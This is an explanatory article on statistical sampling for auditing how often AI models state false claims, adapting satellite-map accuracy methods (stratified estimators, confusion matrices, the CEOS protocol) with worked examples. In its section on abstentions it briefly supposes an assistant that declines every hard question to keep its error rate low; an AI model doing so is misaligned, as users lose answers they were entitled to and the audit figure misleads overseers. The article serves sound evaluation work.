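# Sampling methods for auditing the factual accuracy of AI model outputs

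## What an accuracy audit estimates, and the terms it uses

An accuracy audit estimates how often a system's outputs are correct when there are too many to check. Auditors draw a random sample, people check each output in it carefully, and the results give an estimate for the whole set, with a stated margin of error. The theory comes from survey statistics, and scientists who make maps from satellite images have used it for decades. Language models raise the same problem because they produce far more text than any staff could read.

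An accuracy audit can estimate what share of the factual claims an assistant made last week were false. Developers already publish figures that look like such estimates. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing switched on, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five domains, including law and finance. OpenAI used a model with web access to look for factual errors in responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. How reliable such a figure is depends on what it counts, how the responses were chosen and how good the checking was.

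### Population, frame and sample

The audited population is the complete, defined set of outputs that the accuracy figure describes. Here it might be every factual claim in the assistant's answers from Monday to Sunday. Suppose there were 1,000,000 such claims and 80,000 of them, or 8%, were false. Nobody knows how many claims were false, so the audit is done to estimate that number.

The set needs a careful definition because the choice of unit changes the result. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the 2025 release of GPT-5, the older model o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong, but 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. "False" also needs a definition. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) counts a statement as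 a hallucination if the model makes it without qualification and an expert judges it incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. Under that definition, a true statement with no adequate source counts as a hallucination, although it would not count as an error in an audit of falsehood alone.

The sampling frame is the list or log auditors draw from, and it is often narrower than the population they care about. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes replaying past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would produce disallowed content. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve models, excluded multimodal ones, and sampled uniformly from the rest. Although the sample was random, the result strictly covers only conversations in the frame. If people who opt out ask different kinds of questions, a larger sample from the same frame would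 not show the difference.

A probability sample is one drawn at random so that every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection. That chance is the unit's inclusion probability. The chances need not be equal. Auditors who worry about medical advice might take 1 in 100 of the medical claims and 1 in 1,000 of everything else, in which case each sampled medical claim stands for 100 claims and each of the others for 1,000. These numbers are the weights, the inverses of the inclusion probabilities, and they enter the estimate directly:

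estimated share false = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

Here N is the number of claims in the population, yᵢ is 1 if sampled claim i is false and 0 if it is true, πᵢ is its inclusion probability, and the sum runs over the sample. If every claim has the same chance of selection, the formula reduces to the proportion of false claims in the sample. Pinterest uses a related formula every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company gives risky-looking and widely viewed items a higher chance of selection, then divides by that chance so that oversampling doesn't inflate the estimate.

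### Reference labels, and the error an audit can state

Someone must then judge carefully whether each sampled claim is true, and this judgement is called the reference label. In *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, the guidelines of an international committee of satellite agencies, Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) avoid the phrase "ground truth" because reference data always contain some errors, even when people collect them on site. They ask only for the best practical determination, made by people who have not seen the label they are checking.

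Suppose the auditors draw 1,000 claims with equal chances and find 83 false, giving an estimate of 8.3%. Another draw might have given 7.6% or 9.1%, and the standard error measures this spread over the possible samples. For a simple random sample it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated share and n is the sample size, which comes to 0.87 percentage points here. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, in this case from 6.6% to 10.0%. If the auditors repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The size of the population hardly affects the interval, which would be almost the same if the 1,000 claims were drawn from ten million.

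Bias is the gap between the true value and the average of the estimates over all the samples the auditors could have drawn. An unbiased method can still give a wrong estimate from any one sample, but its errors average to zero across all possible samples. A larger sample makes these random errors smaller but does not reduce bias. Suppose 8% of the claims are false, and the checkers catch all of them but wrongly reject 2% of the true ones. Their estimates will centre on 9.8%, whether they check a thousand claims or a hundred thousand, and the confidence interval will not reveal the bias.

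To justify what the interval does cover, the auditors only need to have selected claims at random with known probabilities. They don't need a theory of why the assistant makes errors or on which topics it makes the most. Statisticians call this design-based inference.

### Three quantities that share the name "accuracy"

Most published accuracy figures for language models are scores on a fixed list of questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older model scored slightly higher on the usual measure, the share of questions answered correctly, but made nearly three times as many errors.

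Such a score can support a conclusion about how these models did on these questions, but not about what share of last week's claims were false, because the people who wrote the test chose the questions, often for their difficulty. Questions taken from real conversations can also be unrepresentative. OpenAI draws on real conversations for its "Production Benchmarks" for unsafe content, but it builds them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

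Accuracy on the questions users actually ask is a property of a finite population. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) treats the conversations a system handled over some period as a fixed set with one true average, which the audit estimates. The sample above therefore supports a conclusion about last week's accuracy, but not by itself about next week's, when users may ask about other things and the developer may have changed the model.

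A third quantity is accuracy over an imagined universe of possible questions. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposed that evaluators treat their test questions as a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, and compute standard errors on that basis. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of models on language-teaching work, likewise treats its 1,000 tasks as draws from a hypothetical super-population of such tasks. In its February 2026 announcement *New Report*, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the listed questions) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider universe of similar questions).

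The two measures have different error bars. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 test questions correctly. As a score on those 500 questions, 80% is uncertain only because the model might answer differently on another run, and repeated runs reduce that uncertainty. If 80% is used as an estimate for the wider universe, it also depends on which 500 questions were chosen for the test, and the simple formula gives an interval from 76.5% to 83.5%. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

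Generalized accuracy helps auditors judge whether one model's lead over another would hold on a new set of similar questions. But no list of all such questions exists to sample from, so no test question has a known inclusion probability, and the interval is only as reliable as the assumption that the questions behave like random draws. Tyukavina and colleagues call this model-based inference, a legitimate approach whose validity depends on whether the statistical model fits. It is a weak basis for certifying how often an assistant misleads its users, because that requires sampling what the assistant told those users.

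### Why random selection matters more than sample size

Suppose users of the assistant with 80,000 false claims in a million complain about a quarter of the false claims and about one in 92 of the true ones. The complaints queue holds 20,000 false claims and 10,000 true ones. A team carefully checks all 30,000 and reports that 67% are false, which is more than eight times the true rate of 8%. If the team treats the queue as a random sample, the formula gives a narrow interval of 66.1% to 67.2%. The random sample of 1,000 claims required checking only a thirtieth as many claims, and its interval of 6.6% to 10.0% contains the true rate.

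Milder selection is more dangerous because it gives a plausible estimate, whereas 67% might not fool anyone. If a false claim is twice as likely as a true one to reach the reviewers, the share they find false will settle near 14.8%, and with 50,000 reviewed claims the interval will run from 14.5% to 15.1%. Reviewing more claims only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Kawano and colleagues simulated selection of about this strength on real ratings of chatbot answers and saw the same pattern.

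The team could correct for the selection afterwards only if it knew how likely each claim was to draw a complaint, which it cannot learn from the labels alone. Some claims may have had no chance of drawing one. A falsehood so convincing that no user doubts it never enters the queue, and weighting the claims that did enter cannot make up for its absence.

Complaint-driven samples still allow a fair comparison of models on hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI expects the absolute error rates on these conversations to be much higher than the true rates in production. Complaints are also an unreliable measure of trends. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the prevalence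 they estimated from random samples.

### The confusion matrix

Checking a claim by hand is slow, so the assistant's developer might also run an automated checker over all 1,000,000 claims, marking each one "supported" or "unsupported". The checker makes mistakes of its own. A confusion matrix is a table that crosses the labels it assigned with the reference labels. In this invented case the shares of the whole population are:

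| Checker's label | Reference label: false | Reference label: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Supported | 2% | 88% | 90% |
| Total | 8% | 92% | 100% |

The checker's overall accuracy, the share of claims it judges correctly, is 94%. A checker that marked every claim "supported" would still score 92%. When errors are rare, the two class-by-class measures are more informative than overall accuracy.

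User's accuracy is the share of units with a given label that are labeled correctly. Of the claims marked "unsupported", 6 in 10 are false, so the user's accuracy of that label is 60%. The name comes from mapping, where a map's user wants to know whether a patch marked as forest really is forest. Machine-learning researchers call this measure precision. Producer's accuracy, which they call recall, is the share of units truly belonging to a class that received the right label. The checker caught 6 of every 8 false claims, so its producer's accuracy for that class is 75%.

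The audit estimates the bottom row of the table. Counting the checker's labels would put the share of false claims at 10%, because the 4% it wrongly flagged outweigh the 2% it missed. The two kinds of mistake could have cancelled out, but nobody can know that without reference labels. The problem grows as errors become rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule and a labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items, about half of the items it flags will be acceptable.

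The entries must be shares of the population, not raw counts from the sample. Suppose auditors check 500 claims from each row and find 300 false among the "unsupported" and 11 among the "supported". Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 31% (311 in 1,000). Weighting the rows by their shares of all claims (10% unsupported, 90% supported) gives 8.0%.

Map makers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Software assigns every pixel of a satellite image a class such as forest or cropland, at low cost but with some errors, much as the automated checker marks every claim. In both cases, people carefully check a small random sample to measure the errors in the automated labels. Tyukavina and colleagues regard a map without an accuracy assessment as an untested hypothesis, and they recommend setting aside at least 30% of a mapping project's budget for the assessment. They also advise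 against reporting a forest's area by counting the pixels marked as forest, since the map's errors carry over into the count. OpenAI's figure of under 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking has the same problem, because it came from a model acting as grader.

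## How the accuracy of satellite maps is assessed

Map makers usually draw a separate sample from each map class so that rare classes get enough checks. They then need to weight the results for each class by its share of the map's pixels, which a computer can count exactly. *Using known map category marginal frequencies to improve estimates of thematic map accuracy* (Card, 1982) showed how these shares improve accuracy estimates. Analysts can calculate the estimates the same way whether they draw pixels from the whole map and sort them by class afterwards or draw separately within each class.

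*Assessing Classification Probabilities for Thematic Maps* (1993) showed that the right formula for accuracy depends on how analysts selected the pixels. If they drew them from the whole map without regard to class, they can compute both user's and producer's accuracy from the raw counts. If they drew a separate sample from each map class, the raw counts still give user's accuracy, but analysts need to weight the counts by each class's share of the map to compute producer's accuracy.

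In 1998 Stehman and Czaplewski divided an accuracy assessment into three parts, which helps to locate faults in it. The sampling design is the procedure for choosing which pixels to check. The response design is everything used to decide whether the map's label for a pixel is right, including the images people consult, the class definitions and the rules for hard cases. The analysis turns the results into estimates and standard errors.

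*Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) gives recommendations for all three parts, with formulas and a worked example. The journal version followed in 2014, and Tyukavina and colleagues call its formulas perhaps the best known in the field. Stehman and Foody added general principles in 2019, including that an assessment should report standard errors and be reproducible. The current standard is the protocol that Tyukavina and colleagues edited for the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS). Version 1.1, from November 2025, updates guidelines from 2006, which did not cover area estimation.

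### The stratified estimator

A stratum is a group into which analysts divide the population before sampling, with every unit in exactly one group. For a map, the strata are usually the map's own classes. The analysts draw a random sample from each stratum, determine the reference label of every sampled pixel, and fill in a confusion matrix. The estimated share of the whole map in row i and column j is

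pᵢⱼ = Wᵢ × nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

Here Wᵢ is the share of the map with label i, nᵢ is the number of pixels sampled from that stratum, and nᵢⱼ is the number of those whose reference label is j. If a class covers 2% of the map and 66 of its 75 sampled pixels have the matching reference label, the cell gets 0.02 × 66/75, or 1.76% of the map. The accuracy measures follow from these shares:

overall accuracy: O = Σ pᵢᵢ

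user's accuracy of class i: Uᵢ = pᵢᵢ / pᵢ₊

producer's accuracy of class j: Pⱼ = pⱼⱼ / p₊ⱼ

The sum is over the diagonal of the matrix, where the map label and reference label agree. The row total pᵢ₊ equals Wᵢ, the share of the map with label i. The column total p₊ⱼ is the estimated share that actually belongs to class j.

That column total is also the area estimate. For a class k it is

p₊ₖ = Σᵢ Wᵢ × nᵢₖ / nᵢ

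and multiplying it by the map's total area gives the answer in pixels or hectares. This is the stratified estimator. It is the same as weighting each sampled unit by the inverse of its inclusion probability: a pixel from a stratum of Nᵢ pixels had a chance nᵢ/Nᵢ of selection, so it stands for Nᵢ/nᵢ pixels. The standard error is

SE(p₊ₖ) = √( Σᵢ Wᵢ² × qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (nᵢ − 1) )

where qᵢ = nᵢₖ/nᵢ is the fraction of stratum i's sample with reference label k. Each stratum contributes one term, and because Wᵢ enters as a square, a stratum that covers most of the map can dominate the total even if the class is very rare there. The same formula gives the standard error of overall accuracy if qᵢ is the fraction of correctly labelled pixels. For user's accuracy only one stratum matters, and the standard error is √(Uᵢ(1 − Uᵢ)/(nᵢ − 1)). Producer's accuracy has a longer formula, since the quantity on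 the bottom of its fraction is itself an estimate from several strata.

### How many pixels, and from which strata

Olofsson and colleagues apply the formulas to an invented map of forest change between 2000 and 2010, with ten million pixels, each 30 metres square. The software has labelled 2% of the pixels as deforestation, 1.5% as forest gain, 32% as stable forest and 64.5% as stable non-forest. Before sampling, the analysts correct the map's obvious mistakes.

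For a simple random sample, the usual formula for the number of units is n = z²O(1 − O)/d². O is the overall accuracy that the analysts expect, d is the margin of error they will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Tyukavina and colleagues give the case of an expected accuracy of 90% and a margin of 2 percentage points, which requires 864 units. With strata, the corresponding formula is

n ≈ (Σ WᵢSᵢ / SE)²

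where SE is the standard error the analysts want for overall accuracy and Sᵢ = √(Uᵢ(1 − Uᵢ)) measures how mixed the right and wrong labels are within stratum i. Olofsson and colleagues guess user's accuracies of 70% for deforestation, 60% for forest gain, 90% for stable forest and 95% for stable non-forest. The sum comes to 0.253, and a target standard error of 1 percentage point gives n = 641.

The formula requires the accuracies that the sample is meant to measure, so they have to be guessed first. Olofsson and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with different guesses. Tyukavina and colleagues suggest a pilot sample of about 50 units per stratum when the work can be done in rounds. A poor guess wastes effort or leaves the margin of error too wide, but it does not bias the result.

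The analysts must then divide the 641 pixels among the strata. Proportional allocation gives each stratum a sample in proportion to its size, and equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. Olofsson and colleagues compare both with three compromises, which fix the sample for each of the two change classes at 100, 75 or 50 pixels and share out the rest by area. The sample sizes appear below in the order deforestation, forest gain, stable forest, stable non-forest, with the standard errors they expected from each:

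| Allocation | Sample sizes | Overall accuracy | User's accuracy, deforestation | Area of deforestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 160, 160, 160, 160 | 1.3 points | 3.6 points | 4,035 ha |
| 100 per change class | 100, 100, 149, 292 | 1.1 points | 4.6 points | 3,307 ha |
| 75 per change class | 75, 75, 165, 325 | 1.1 points | 5.3 points | 3,138 ha |
| 50 per change class | 50, 50, 182, 358 | 1.0 points | 6.5 points | 3,125 ha |
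| Proportional | 13, 10, 205, 413 | 1.0 points | 13.2 points | 3,600 ha |

Proportional allocation samples only 13 pixels labelled as deforestation, so the label's user's accuracy remains almost unknown. Equal allocation measures that accuracy best but gives the worst estimate of deforested area. It samples just 160 pixels from a stratum of 6.45 million, so each pixel of missed deforestation found there adds more than 40,000 pixels to the estimate. Olofsson and colleagues choose 75 pixels per change class as a compromise.

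Neyman allocation minimises the standard error of one chosen quantity by making each stratum's sample size proportional to WᵢSᵢ, so larger or more internally mixed strata get more checks. With the guesses above, the best allocation for estimating overall accuracy would be 23, 19, 243 and 356 pixels. For estimating the deforested area, Sᵢ must instead measure how mixed deforested and other pixels are within each stratum, and the best allocation becomes 69, 0, 190 and 382.

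The planners got that zero by assuming that no pixel mapped as forest gain was really deforested. Taken literally, it would give those pixels no chance of selection, so the sample would no longer be a probability sample. Tyukavina and colleagues advise replacing a zero with a small guess, such as 0.01%, before the calculation. They also repeat an old rule of thumb of at least 50 units per stratum. With 50 units, the standard error of user's accuracy is about 7 percentage points if the true figure is 60%, and about 4 if it is 90%.

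Analysts can save money by sampling in clusters, which are groups of units selected together, such as a block of neighbouring pixels that requires buying only one detailed image. But neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, so each additional pixel in a block adds less information. Olofsson and colleagues cite research on European land cover in which a block of 10 by 10 kilometres provided no more information than 25 points scattered at random. They recommend clusters only where the saving is large or the purpose requires them.

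### The deforestation estimate

In the example, three analysts examine each sampled pixel in Google Earth and in images from Landsat, the American satellite series. The map also came from Landsat images, which Olofsson and colleagues accept because people studying one place closely should do better than software classifying ten million pixels. The table shows the resulting counts, with the estimated shares of the whole map in brackets. Rounding reduced the sample from the planned 641 pixels to 640.

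| Map label | Reference: deforestation | Reference: forest gain | Reference: stable forest | Reference: stable non-forest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 66 (1.76%) | 0 | 5 (0.13%) | 4 (0.11%) | 75 (2.0%) |
| Forest gain | 0 | 55 (1.10%) | 8 (0.16%) | 12 (0.24%) | 75 (1.5%) |
| Stable forest | 1 (0.19%) | 0 | 153 (29.67%) | 11 (2.13%) | 165 (32.0%) |
| Stable non-forest | 2 (0.40%) | 1 (0.20%) | 9 (1.79%) | 313 (62.12%) | 325 (64.5%) |
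| Total | 69 (2.35%) | 56 (1.30%) | 175 (31.75%) | 340 (64.60%) | 640 (100%) |

Overall accuracy is 95% ± 2 points, but the map is less accurate for deforestation, with a user's accuracy of 88% ± 7 points and a producer's accuracy of 75% ± 21 points. The map therefore missed an estimated 25% of the deforestation, though the true share could be between 4% and 46%. Raw sample counts would have put producer's accuracy at 96%, because the map correctly labels 66 of the 69 deforested pixels in the sample.

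The map shows 200,000 pixels of deforestation, but the sample gives an estimate of 235,086. Nine of the 75 pixels checked in the deforestation stratum had not been deforested. Each pixel checked there represents about 2,667 pixels on the map, so these errors remove 24,000 from the total. The analysts also found one deforested pixel among the 165 they checked in stable forest and two among the 325 in stable non-forest. These pixels each represent far more of the map, 19,394 pixels in stable forest and 19,846 in stable non-forest, so the three together add 59,086.

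These three pixels also cause most of the uncertainty, since about 95% of the variance comes from the two stable strata. The standard error is 34,907 pixels (misprinted as 34,097 in the manuscript's text), and the 95% margin is 68,418 pixels, or 6,158 hectares. The interval runs from roughly 167,000 to 304,000 pixels, which includes the map's figure of 200,000. The sample gives a better estimate than the map, but it does not show that the map undercounts deforestation.

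Another sample could easily have contained one missed pixel, or five. If the true rates are one in 165 and two in 325, about one sample in twenty would contain none. The analysts would then have reported around 176,000 pixels with a margin of 15,000, which would be less accurate but seem much more precise. The formula treats a stratum with no observed cases as if it certainly contained none. Tyukavina and colleagues warn against this interpretation and recommend other interval methods when a sample contains no errors. By one such method, 100 checks without an error are still compatible with an error rate of 2.3%.

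A worked example from Nepal in the CEOS protocol has the same pattern. Its pilot sample took 100 pixels from each of six strata. Forest loss was found in 85 of the pixels from the stratum mapped as loss, but in only one from stable non-forest, which covers 46% of the country. That one pixel accounts for nearly 60% of the variance of the forest loss estimate, and more than half of the estimated loss lies outside the stratum mapped as loss. Halving the standard error, from about 20% of the estimate to 10%, would require 1,366 pixels under Neyman allocation, with the largest share in stable non-forest.

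Checking more pixels in the large strata takes a lot of work. In the deforestation example, cutting the margin of error from 29% of the estimate to 10% would take about 5,400 pixels under the same allocation. Predicting where the missed cases are takes less work. Errors of omission tend to occur along the edges of mapped patches, where a pixel straddles two kinds of land, so analysts can put a narrow ring around each patch into its own stratum. In Nepal the ring was one pixel wide, and 5 of the 100 pixels checked in it were forest loss. Because this stratum is small, each missed case found in it represents relatively few others and adds less to the standard error.

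### Why pixel counts are biased and map-based strata are not

Counting pixels misstates an area because false detections and omissions don't necessarily cancel out. Counting the automated checker's labels misstated the share of false claims for the same reason. In the example, the map has an estimated 24,000 false detections of deforestation and 59,000 omissions. Forest gain has the opposite imbalance, with 150,000 pixels on the map and about 130,000 estimated from the sample. Subtracting gain from deforestation gives a net loss of 50,000 pixels on the map and 105,000 from the estimates, though the estimates for deforestation and gain both have wide margins of error.

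A count has no sampling error because it includes every pixel, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy than an estimate from 640 pixels, since repeating the count would reproduce the same bias. Map makers can afterwards adjust a map until its count matches the sample estimate. Tyukavina and colleagues point out that the adjusted map still contains errors, which balance out over the region as a whole.

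Using the same faulty map to define the strata does not bias the estimate. Let Nᵢₖ be the number of pixels in stratum i that truly belong to class k, Nᵢ the number of pixels in that stratum, and N the number in the whole map. Because the analysts drew pixels at random within each stratum, the sample fraction nᵢₖ/nᵢ equals Nᵢₖ/Nᵢ on average. Multiplying this fraction by the stratum's weight, Wᵢ = Nᵢ/N, gives Nᵢₖ/N on average, and summing over the strata gives the true share of class k. This holds even if every map label is wrong, so strata assigned by coin flips would also give an unbiased estimate.

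The quality of the map affects only the precision of the area estimate. In the deforestation example, a simple random sample of 640 pixels would have given a standard error of about 60,000 pixels instead of 34,907, and the analysts would have needed nearly 1,900 pixels to match that precision without strata. Tyukavina and colleagues dislike the common description of such figures as "error-adjusted" areas because the estimate comes from the reference labels, and analysts could produce one without a map.

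Analysts can reuse the same reference labels to test a later, corrected version of the map or a competitor's map of the same region. They must still use the weights from the original strata, because those weights reflect how likely each pixel was to be selected.

### The dispute over kappa

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when one class dominates, and the kappa coefficient was partly an answer to this problem. It compares the observed accuracy with the agreement one might expect by chance:

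κ = (O − E) / (1 − E), with E = Σ pᵢ₊ × p₊ᵢ

E is the agreement that would result from scattering the map's labels over the region at random while keeping each label's share the same. If 5% of a region has changed and a map marks everything as unchanged, O and E are both 0.95 and kappa is zero, which is appropriate because the map is useless for finding change.

Olofsson and colleagues nevertheless strongly discourage using kappa, as does the CEOS protocol. They object that kappa does not describe anything a user of the map would encounter. In the deforestation example it is 0.89, although 95% of the pixels are correctly labelled. They also reject its notion of chance, because the proportions of labels on a map come from classifying images and are not random. Kappa is also so highly correlated with overall accuracy that it adds little to it. *Death to kappa*, a 2011 paper by Pontius and Millones,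 also criticises the measure, but image-analysis software can still calculate it.

Producer's accuracy handles the original problem better. For the map that marks everything as unchanged, the producer's accuracy of the "change" class is zero, which also shows which class failed. In the deforestation example, neither 0.89 nor 0.95 reveals that a quarter of the deforestation is missing. The F1 score, which machine-learning researchers often use to combine user's and producer's accuracy, is 0.81 for that class. But F1 gives omissions and false detections equal weight, and they often aren't equally important. An agency that sends officers to stop illegal logging may prefer missing some clearings to sending officers to intact forest.

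Overall accuracy can also hide differences between maps. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a comparison of several global surface water maps, all with overall accuracies between 98% and 100%. In the part of the sample drawn from shorelines, lakes and river banks, where errors are likely, accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%. The protocol therefore calls for reporting user's and producer's accuracy for every class, with standard errors, and the whole confusion matrix so that readers can calculate other measures.

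### What the CEOS protocol requires

Much of the protocol concerns planning and documentation and would apply to almost any accuracy audit. Under the protocol, map makers should plan the assessment and set aside 30% of the budget for it before they start the map. The suggested share in the 2006 guidelines was at least a third. The protocol gives more weight to the quality and independence of reference labels than to their number.

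Independence requires more than hiding the map's labels from the people who assign reference labels, and the protocol grades it in three levels. At the lowest level, map makers test the map on examples set aside from its training data. This is acceptable only if the training data were a probability sample, and even then the protocol advises against it, because mistakes common to the training and reference labels will make the map look more accurate than it is. The middle level uses a separate sample and labellers who cannot see the map's labels, though the labellers may be on the same team as the map makers. At the highest level, a separate organisation does the assessment.

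The labels must also be more accurate than the map, so labellers need better source data or a more careful procedure. They can record how confident they are and name a second-choice label for ambiguous pixels. Several labellers can then focus their discussion on the doubtful cases. Tyukavina and colleagues insist that these cases stay in the analysis, and that nobody uses the second choice simply to reduce disagreements with the map.

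Under the protocol, map makers should document every departure from the plan. For example, cloud may hide a sampled pixel, or a field team may be unable to reach a site safely. Olofsson and colleagues treat such a pixel as having had no chance of selection, and want the report to state what proportion of the sample was lost. Moving pixels, or discarding them because they lie close together, may also make the true selection probabilities impossible to work out. Design-based inference does not require sampled pixels to be far apart.

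Map makers should publish the reference label of every sampled pixel, along with the data behind it, so that others can check the work. Where privacy or ownership prevents this, they can remove the locations. The protocol allows an exception for organisations that keep a reference set for testing other people's maps. They may withhold the labels to prevent map makers from training on them, but they should then state the reason prominently and publish other evidence of quality, such as how often their labellers agreed.

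CEOS divides map validation into four stages. Stage 1 allows a small, non-random sample. Stage 2 requires a probability sample and peer-reviewed publication, and stage 3 adds full adherence to good practice, including standard errors. A map reaches stage 4 when its makers repeat the assessment for each new version or year. Many published maps still do not meet these standards. A global accuracy figure is also a poor guide to accuracy in any one country, so Tyukavina and colleagues advise anyone using a global map locally to assess that area separately.

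### When there is no probability sample

Sometimes the only reference data come from places that were easy to reach, such as fields beside a road. Assessors can then either limit their claim to the places that had a chance of selection or use model-based inference, which relies on a statistical model instead of random selection. The CEOS protocol allows model-based inference, but its core recommendation is design-based inference. Map makers have used models mainly to allow for errors in the reference labels and to show how map quality varies from place to place. Roadside observations can also supplement a probability sample, though they generally improve precision only modestly.

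Model-assisted estimation does not depend on a correct model. Analysts draw a probability sample and use a model or an existing map only to reduce the standard error. In one study that Tyukavina and colleagues cite, existing maps with 30-metre pixels cut the standard error for tree-cover loss in Peru from 9.1% to 5.1%. A poorly fitting model would have reduced the standard error less, but the inference would still have been based on the probability sample.

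The protocol also separates accuracy from the uncertainty scores that many classification programs produce. Those scores measure how consistently a program gives the same label across repeated runs. A program that consistently labels orchards as forest will score well, and only a comparison with independent reference labels will reveal the error.

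## Applying the map method to generated text

Auditors can apply the map method to generated text step by step, using an automated checker's verdicts in place of the map. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, note that modern maps come from complex machine-learning models whose errors are hard to characterise. They cite research in which people who labelled detailed images found 40% to 47% more forest in the world's drylands than earlier maps had shown. Auditors of text must also settle several questions that map makers rarely face:

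| Map | Generated text | What the auditors must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Audited population of outputs | Dates, products, model versions, users, languages |
| Pixel | Claim or whole answer | How to split text into claims, and whether widely read answers count more |
| Map class | Checker's verdict | Which verdicts to use, and where to put claims on which the checker fails |
| Reference class | Careful human judgement | What counts as false, and how to treat claims that nobody can settle |
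| Area of a class | Number of false claims | How to report abstentions and minor errors |

### Which outputs to count

Auditors have to choose which conversations in a log to cover, whereas a mapped region already has a border. A window of one day may catch an unusual event, such as an election that prompts many users to ask about recent news. A window of three months may span several model versions, in which case the average describes none of them. Auditors also decide whether to include business customers, voice conversations and languages other than English. If privacy settings keep some conversations out of the sampling frame, auditors should publish the figure as an estimate for the narrower population that remains.

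Some outputs reach far more people than others. A search engine may show one generated summary to a million users. Counting each summary once gives the share of summaries that are wrong, while counting every view, as Pinterest does, gives the share of views that are of a wrong summary. For private chats the two shares are nearly the same, because usually only one person reads each answer.

### Splitting answers into claims

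The pixels of a map are all the same size, but the number of claims in a text depends on how the auditor splits it. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" could count as one claim or as three. If an assistant gets the year wrong, one claim out of one is false under the first rule, and one out of three under the second. The audited error rate therefore depends on the splitting rule as well as on the assistant, so comparing two assistants is fair only if the same rule applies to both.

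Auditors can avoid the problem by judging whole answers, but an answer with one wrong date then counts the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. They also cannot calculate the share of answers with errors from the share of false claims, or the reverse, because the relationship depends on how errors are spread across answers. Suppose 6.2% of claims are false and every answer contains 20 claims. If the errors fall independently, about 72% of answers contain at least one. If errors tend to cluster in the same answers, the share is lower, at about 50% in a standard statistical model with a modest correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same answer.

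*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of factual errors in longer conversations, uses both units. For questions on law, research and medicine, software extracts individual claims. For programming questions, the judge assesses the whole response, because a function defined earlier in the answer would seem not to exist if the judge saw only the line that calls it. The extractor keeps only claims that come with a reference. That suits a test of citations, but if an audit of everything the assistant said used this extractor, it could never sample statements without a reference.

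Fan and colleagues sample five claims from each answer, so a claim in a short answer is more likely to be sampled than one in a long answer. If one answer has 5 claims, none of them false, and another has 50, of which 10 are false, then 18% of all 55 claims are false, but sampling five from each answer would give an estimate of 10% on average. To estimate the share of all claims that are false, auditors need to weight each sampled claim by the number of claims in its answer divided by the number sampled from that answer.

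### Verdicts, reference labels and abstentions

The checker's verdicts take the place of map classes and define the strata. Every claim needs exactly one verdict before sampling starts. If the checker crashes on a claim or cannot open a web page, that claim should go into a separate stratum for such failures, because dropping it would remove it from the population.

The checker's verdicts can differ from the reference classes. A checker might sort claims into "supported", "contradicted" and "unverifiable", while people decide only whether each one is true or false. People will also be unable to settle some claims. The auditors can put these in their own reference class and report its share, so that readers can see how much the error rate depends on them. The auditors also need a rule about dates, because a claim about who holds an office may have been true when the assistant made it and false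 by the time someone checks it.

Checking claims is slow. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and judge more than 120 claims from ten responses about research papers. This took around ten hours because the students had to understand the papers first. At that pace, 600 claims would take about 50 hours.

An answer such as "I don't know" contains no factual claim, so it is left out of a population of claims. An assistant that declined every hard question could have a very low error rate but be of little use. Auditors should therefore report the share of questions declined separately, using answers as the unit. In a side experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 declined more often with its reasoning mode on than with it off, especially on questions about obscure facts. Comparing only the claims that the two versions made would have hidden part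 of that difference.

### An audit of 100,000 claims

Suppose an assistant gave 5,000 answers in a week, each with 20 claims, and a checker marked 90% of the 100,000 claims as supported, 3% as contradicted and 7% as unverifiable. The auditors sample at random from these strata, drawing 400 supported, 100 contradicted and 100 unverifiable claims. People who cannot see the checker's verdicts judge each sampled claim. They find that 12 of the supported claims, 70 of the contradicted claims and 20 of the unverifiable claims are false.

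| Checker's verdict | Share of all claims | Checked | Found false | Estimated share false | Estimated share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 90% | 400 | 12 | 2.7% | 87.3% |
| Contradicted | 3% | 100 | 70 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Unverifiable | 7% | 100 | 20 | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Total | 100% | 600 | 102 | 6.2% | 93.8% |

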